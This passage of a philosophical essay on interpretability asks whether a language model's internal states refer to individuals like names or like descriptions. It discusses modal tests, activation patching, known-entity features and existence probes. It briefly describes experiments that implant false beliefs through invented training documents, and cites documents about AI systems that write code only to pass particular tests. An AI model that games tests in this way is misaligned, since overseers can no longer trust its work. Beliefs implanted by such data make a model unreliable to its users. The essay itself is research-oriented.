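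They then trained the model on invented articles, textbook passages and other documents. Each document assumed that a false claim was true, and the claim appeared in a marked place before the document. After training on ten thousand claims, the model treated a new claim in that place as its own knowledge in 86% of answers to simple questions, compared with 9% for the original model. The lens no longer showed signs that the model registered the claim as false, although the model gave up its new beliefs more easily when challenged than models trained on a single claim.

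With a model like this, a researcher could compare supposing with believing without changing any weights. She could write the sentence about Xenocrates after "Suppose that" in one prompt and put it in the marked place in another. A label should give Stagira in both prompts, and a plain description should give Chalcedon in both. A rigidified description should give Stagira for the supposition and Chalcedon for the belief. She would first have to check that the training hadn't made the model believe suppositions too.

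### Whether the model follows the supposition

A model that ignores the supposition will answer "Stagira" for every kind of state, which makes a plain description look like a name. Yamin, Ghosal and Wilder (2025), in *Can LLMs Reconcile Knowledge Conflicts in Counterfactual Reasoning?*, found that this is a serious risk. They gave GPT-4o and GPT-5 a premise and asked whether one event causes another. The models were right at least 90% of the time when the premise agreed with what they had learned. Accuracy fell to about 50%, the same as guessing, when the premise contradicted it, as in a prompt where heavy rain makes deserts expand. Newer models may do better, but an experimenter can't assume that they will.

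Yamin and colleagues illustrate the difficulty with the question "If Paris were located in Italy, in which country would the Eiffel Tower stand?" The expected answer is Italy, which requires a model to override the stored fact that Paris is in France while still using the fact that the tower is in Paris. The question resembles a modal test, but it doesn't compare a name with a description. A test that makes this comparison might ask "If Lyon were the capital of France, which river would run through Paris?" and then "If Lyon were the capital of France, which river would run through the capital of France?" Someone who understands both questions should answer "the Seine" to the first and name one of Lyon's rivers for the second.

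Models can also make the opposite mistake of responding to a word just because it is nearby. *Counterfactual reasoning* (2023) tested this by following "If cats were vegetarians, people would love them" with a sentence that began "In reality, families feed cats with". The right continuation is "fish", but a model responding only to "vegetarians" will assign a higher probability to "cabbages". Likewise, a model might answer "Chalcedon" because the prompt mentions Xenocrates.

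Both mistakes suggest a control for the Aristotle test. Before placing anything at X, the experimenter can ask in ordinary words where Alexander's teacher would have been born under the supposition and where he was born in reality. If the model answers "Chalcedon" and then "Stagira", it is distinguishing the supposition from reality, and its answer about X is worth interpreting.

### Putting the question to an activation

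A model that handles names correctly in its answers might still do so with internal states that work like descriptions. An interchange intervention can test these states directly. The experimenter takes an activation from a prompt without the supposition and copies it to X in a prompt with the supposition. The later layers must then compute whom the copied state picks out, with information about Xenocrates available from earlier in the prompt.

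The result may depend on the phrase and layer from which the experimenter copies the activation. Suppose it comes from the end of the phrase "Alexander's teacher". In an early layer, the activation may not yet represent Aristotle, so the later layers could resolve the description using the supposition and answer "Chalcedon". In a later layer, the activation may already represent Aristotle, in which case the answer should be "Stagira". This change between layers would show that the method can detect a description when there is one. If an activation from the name "Aristotle" then gave "Stagira" at every layer, that would be much better evidence for a label than the same result without the comparison.

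The Obama neuron would be a good candidate, because Yona and colleagues have used it to retrieve the name of Obama's wife. A researcher could activate it at X after the sentence "Suppose that John McCain had won the 2008 election", and ask who X's spouse is. If the neuron stands for whoever won, the answer should change from Michelle to Cindy, McCain's wife.

Both names might be among the model's most likely answers, so the researcher should compare their probabilities:

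$$D = \log p(\text{Michelle}) - \log p(\text{Cindy})$$

Mentioning McCain will probably make "Cindy" more likely whatever the neuron stands for. The researcher therefore also needs $D$ for a prompt that supposes McCain lost by a wider margin. The useful quantity is

$$D_{\text{McCain wins}} - D_{\text{McCain loses}}$$

This should be close to zero if the neuron works like a name, and strongly negative if it works like "the winner of the 2008 election".

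### A different vehicle or a different referent

A change in the model's answer can come about in two ways, and *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) provides a way to tell them apart. The paper examines how Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". Features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which helped to produce the answer. When the researchers suppressed the Texas features and activated features for California, found using a similar prompt about Oakland, the model answered "Sacramento".

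Suppose the prompt began, "Imagine that Dallas were in California." The correct answer would be "Sacramento", and the model might reach it by activating the California features instead of the Texas ones. It would then be using a different vehicle, and the Texas features could still stand for Texas. But if the Texas features stayed active and now led to "Sacramento", this would suggest that they had stood for "the state containing Dallas" all along. Only the second result would count against treating the Texas features as a name for Texas, and the answer alone can't show which happened.

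A single vehicle can also change greatly while its referent stays the same. *Faithfulness vs. Safety* (2026) describes an experiment in which Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct was given made-up medical evidence that used "toaster" as the name of a treatment. The experiment applied a probe that could distinguish medical from non-medical terms to the model's vector at each mention of the word. After about six mentions, the probe consistently classified "toaster" as a medical intervention. Random sentences from real medical trials didn't have this effect.

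The paper interprets the shift as a rapid loss of what the model originally knew about toasters. However, the probe detects whether the model is treating something as medical, and toasters could be medical in an imagined situation. The model may therefore still be representing toasters, just as someone who imagines Obama as a defeated senator is still thinking about Obama. Alternatively, the made-up evidence may have given "toaster" a new meaning, so that it no longer referred to the kitchen appliance. The probe's output would be the same in either case.

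A researcher could copy the changed vector into an ordinary prompt and ask non-medical questions. If the model's answers still described the thing as browning bread, the vector would have gained a medical property and kept its connection to the old information. For Aristotle, she could take his vector from the prompt about Xenocrates and ask where he was born and whom he taught. Answers that he was born in Stagira and did not teach Alexander would suggest a changed state of the same file.

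### Two networks with the same weights

These tests can show whether a state keeps picking out the same individual. On some theories, they can't show who that individual is.

In *Making AI Intelligible*, Cappelen and Dever tell the story of Lucie, who can't get a mortgage because a neural network has given her a score of 550. She wants to know what makes this number an assessment of her creditworthiness. The bank shows her a diagram with about 150,000 connections, which doesn't help. It then explains that engineers trained the network on millions of old credit cases, and that with different data the same program could have learned to assess people's politics or favorite movies. Cappelen and Dever conclude that what an AI system represents depends partly on things outside it, including its history.

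In Lucie's story, different data would also have produced different weights, so she might still hope to find the answer in the network. A stricter example rules this out. Imagine two women in different countries, both named Maria Keller. By coincidence, their lives have been so similar that people have written word-for-word identical texts about them. One engineer trains a network on the texts about the first woman, and another engineer trains a network on the texts about the second. They use the same design, the same random starting weights and the same order of examples, and their computers make the same calculations.

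The finished networks have the same weights. If $\theta_1$ and $\theta_2$ are those weights, and $T$ is the result of any test that depends only on the weights and a prompt $s$, then

$$\theta_1 = \theta_2 \quad\text{implies}\quad T(\theta_1, s) = T(\theta_2, s)$$

If history fixes reference, the state for "Maria Keller" is about one woman in the first network and about the other in the second. No internal test could find this difference, and that includes probes, ablations, interchange interventions and the modal test. Each state might pass the modal test perfectly, since that test compares a term's referents across situations and doesn't identify the person it starts with. To identify her, a researcher would have to find out which woman the writers of the training texts meant.

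Someone who denies that history fixes reference can reply that the two networks' states have the same content, because the networks contain the same information and would behave the same way anywhere. That content might be "a woman named Maria Keller who grew up by a lake and became a dentist", which fits both women. If a user in one country asks about her neighbor Maria Keller, the conversation connects the answer to the neighbor, whichever network she is using.

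This reply uses one kind of content to explain everything either network does, but it makes mistakes about individuals harder to explain. Suppose both networks represent Maria Keller as left-handed, which the texts don't mention, and only the first woman is. On the historical view, the first network's state is accurate and the second's is mistaken. According to this reply, until a user asks about a particular woman, neither state is about either woman, so neither can be accurate or mistaken about her.

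If a descriptivist added "the woman whom my training texts were about" to the content, the two networks would pick out different women, but an internal test would still not reveal which woman each network picked out. A middle position holds that the name "Maria Keller" in each network's output refers to a different woman because of how people used it, while the networks' internal states share a more general content.

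### Inferences and missing bearers

The inferential tests are the easiest existence tests to run on a network. A researcher could write "X is in Paris. X is ill. Is someone in Paris ill?" and insert the same internal state at both occurrences of X. The answer should be yes if the state came from the name "Obama", and that we can't tell if it came from "somebody". But a state for Vulcan could pass this test even though Vulcan doesn't exist, just as the word "Vulcan" can.

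One might test whether a state has a bearer by looking for a signal that distinguishes real things from nonexistent ones. Researchers have found signals that seem suitable at first.

In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) studied the Gemma 2 models with sparse autoencoders, which are networks that break activations down into a small number of features. They asked the models about basketball players, movies, cities and songs. They called an entity known if the model got at least two facts about it right and unknown if the model got every fact wrong, and they discarded the rest. Across all four types, some features were active almost only for known entities and others almost only for unknown ones. One feature for unknown entities responded to the misspelled "Michael Joordan".

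Strengthening the feature for unknown entities made Gemma 2 2B refuse nearly every question. It also reduced the model's attention to the name, which made stored facts harder to retrieve. Strengthening the feature for known entities could make the model invent facts about a made-up player, Wilson Brown.

Lindsey and colleagues found a related mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku. Features that lead the model to say it can't answer are active by default when a user asks a question, and features for known entities suppress them. The name Michael Jordan activates the known-entity features, so the model answers that he plays basketball. The unfamiliar name Michael Batkin doesn't activate them, so the model declines to name a sport. When the researchers activated the known-entity features for Batkin, the model named a sport, sometimes chess.

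### Familiar or real

Like the probes that distinguish real names from invented ones, these signals could track either existence or familiarity. *Epistemic Familiarity is Associated With Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (2025) separates the two by treating famous fictional things and newly invented ones as different groups. It defines familiarity as how likely the model is to have come across something in training. Adding obscure real people gives four cases:

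| | Familiar to the model | Unfamiliar to the model |
|---|---|---|
| Real | Michael Jordan | Josh Batson |
| Not real | Harry Potter | Orrenhaus Labs |

A signal for existence should group the entries by row, and a signal for familiarity should group them by column. Josh Batson co-wrote the paper on Claude 3.5 Haiku. When he and his colleagues asked the model for a paper by him, features for unknown names were active and the model said it couldn't name one. For the better-known researcher Andrej Karpathy, features for known entities were active, and the model credited him with a famous paper that he didn't write. Ferrando and colleagues also tried 283 songs released after the models' training data ended. The features for unknown entities were more active for these titles, although the songs exist.

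Brzezinka (2026), in *Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?*, made the comparison more systematically with four Polish language models. The main test used 42 famous athletes, 42 obscure real ones and 42 invented names. One of its measures was how concentrated a layer's activity is in a few neurons:

$$\sum_i p_i^2 \qquad\text{where}\qquad p_i = \frac{a_i^2}{\sum_j a_j^2}$$

and $a_i$ is the activation of neuron $i$. If ten neurons are equally active and the rest are silent, the result is 0.1, and if a thousand are equally active, it is 0.001.

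Brzezinka scored how well such measures separate two groups, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. If the measures tracked existence, they should separate obscure real athletes from invented ones but not from famous ones. Instead, they separated famous from obscure athletes almost perfectly (0.97 to 1.00) and obscure from invented athletes less well (0.70 to 0.82). Even these lower scores may partly reflect how the invented names look. They also come from choosing the best layer, and when labels were randomly shuffled in the comparison of famous with invented names, one case in twenty still reached about 0.70.

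The later study by Brzezinka used 1,200 real Polish people and cities at ten levels of popularity, along with 240 invented ones. In models with extensive training on Polish, a probe's familiarity score rose with popularity. For one pair of models, additional training on Polish text increased the correlation between score and popularity from 0.10 to 0.28. The additional training created more chances for these people and cities to appear in the model's training data, but it didn't change whether they exist.

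The scores in Gemma-4 and Qwen3 fit this explanation less well. They separated real names from invented ones but hardly varied with popularity, as we would expect of a signal for existence. However, the largest Qwen3 model in the study answered correctly only 16% of the time, even about the most popular tenth of the real people. A model with so little information about these people seems unlikely to have detected that they exist. The probe may instead have picked up something unusual about the invented names.

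Tests with fictional characters show that models have some information about whether something exists, beyond how familiar it is. Nutter, Roytburg and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto*, gave Qwen3-14B questions such as "Is Harry Potter real or fictional?" and measured the probability of each answer. The model gave Harry Potter a 1% chance of being real, though he must appear very often in its training data. Presumably it learned this from texts that call him a character or discuss his author.

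That information was fragile. Nutter and colleagues trained the model on invented documents about AI systems with odd habits, such as writing code that only passes particular tests. The documents had nothing to do with Harry Potter, but his chance of being real rose to 55%. When the researchers instead trained an earlier version of the model on the documents and added the resulting change in weights to the finished model, his chance rose only to 25%. Anyone who implants a false belief about Alexander's teacher would have to watch for similar side effects.

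Even a more reliable signal could track only the evidence for existence in the training texts. Suppose one of the two sets of texts about Maria Keller is a hoax and the woman it describes never lived. The two networks still have the same weights, so they have the same internal signals. If a name needs a bearer to have meaning, one network has a state about a woman, while the other's state only seems to be about one.

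A model trained only on what astronomers had written by 1870 might well treat both Neptune and Vulcan as real planets, and no one could tell from its activations that only Neptune exists.
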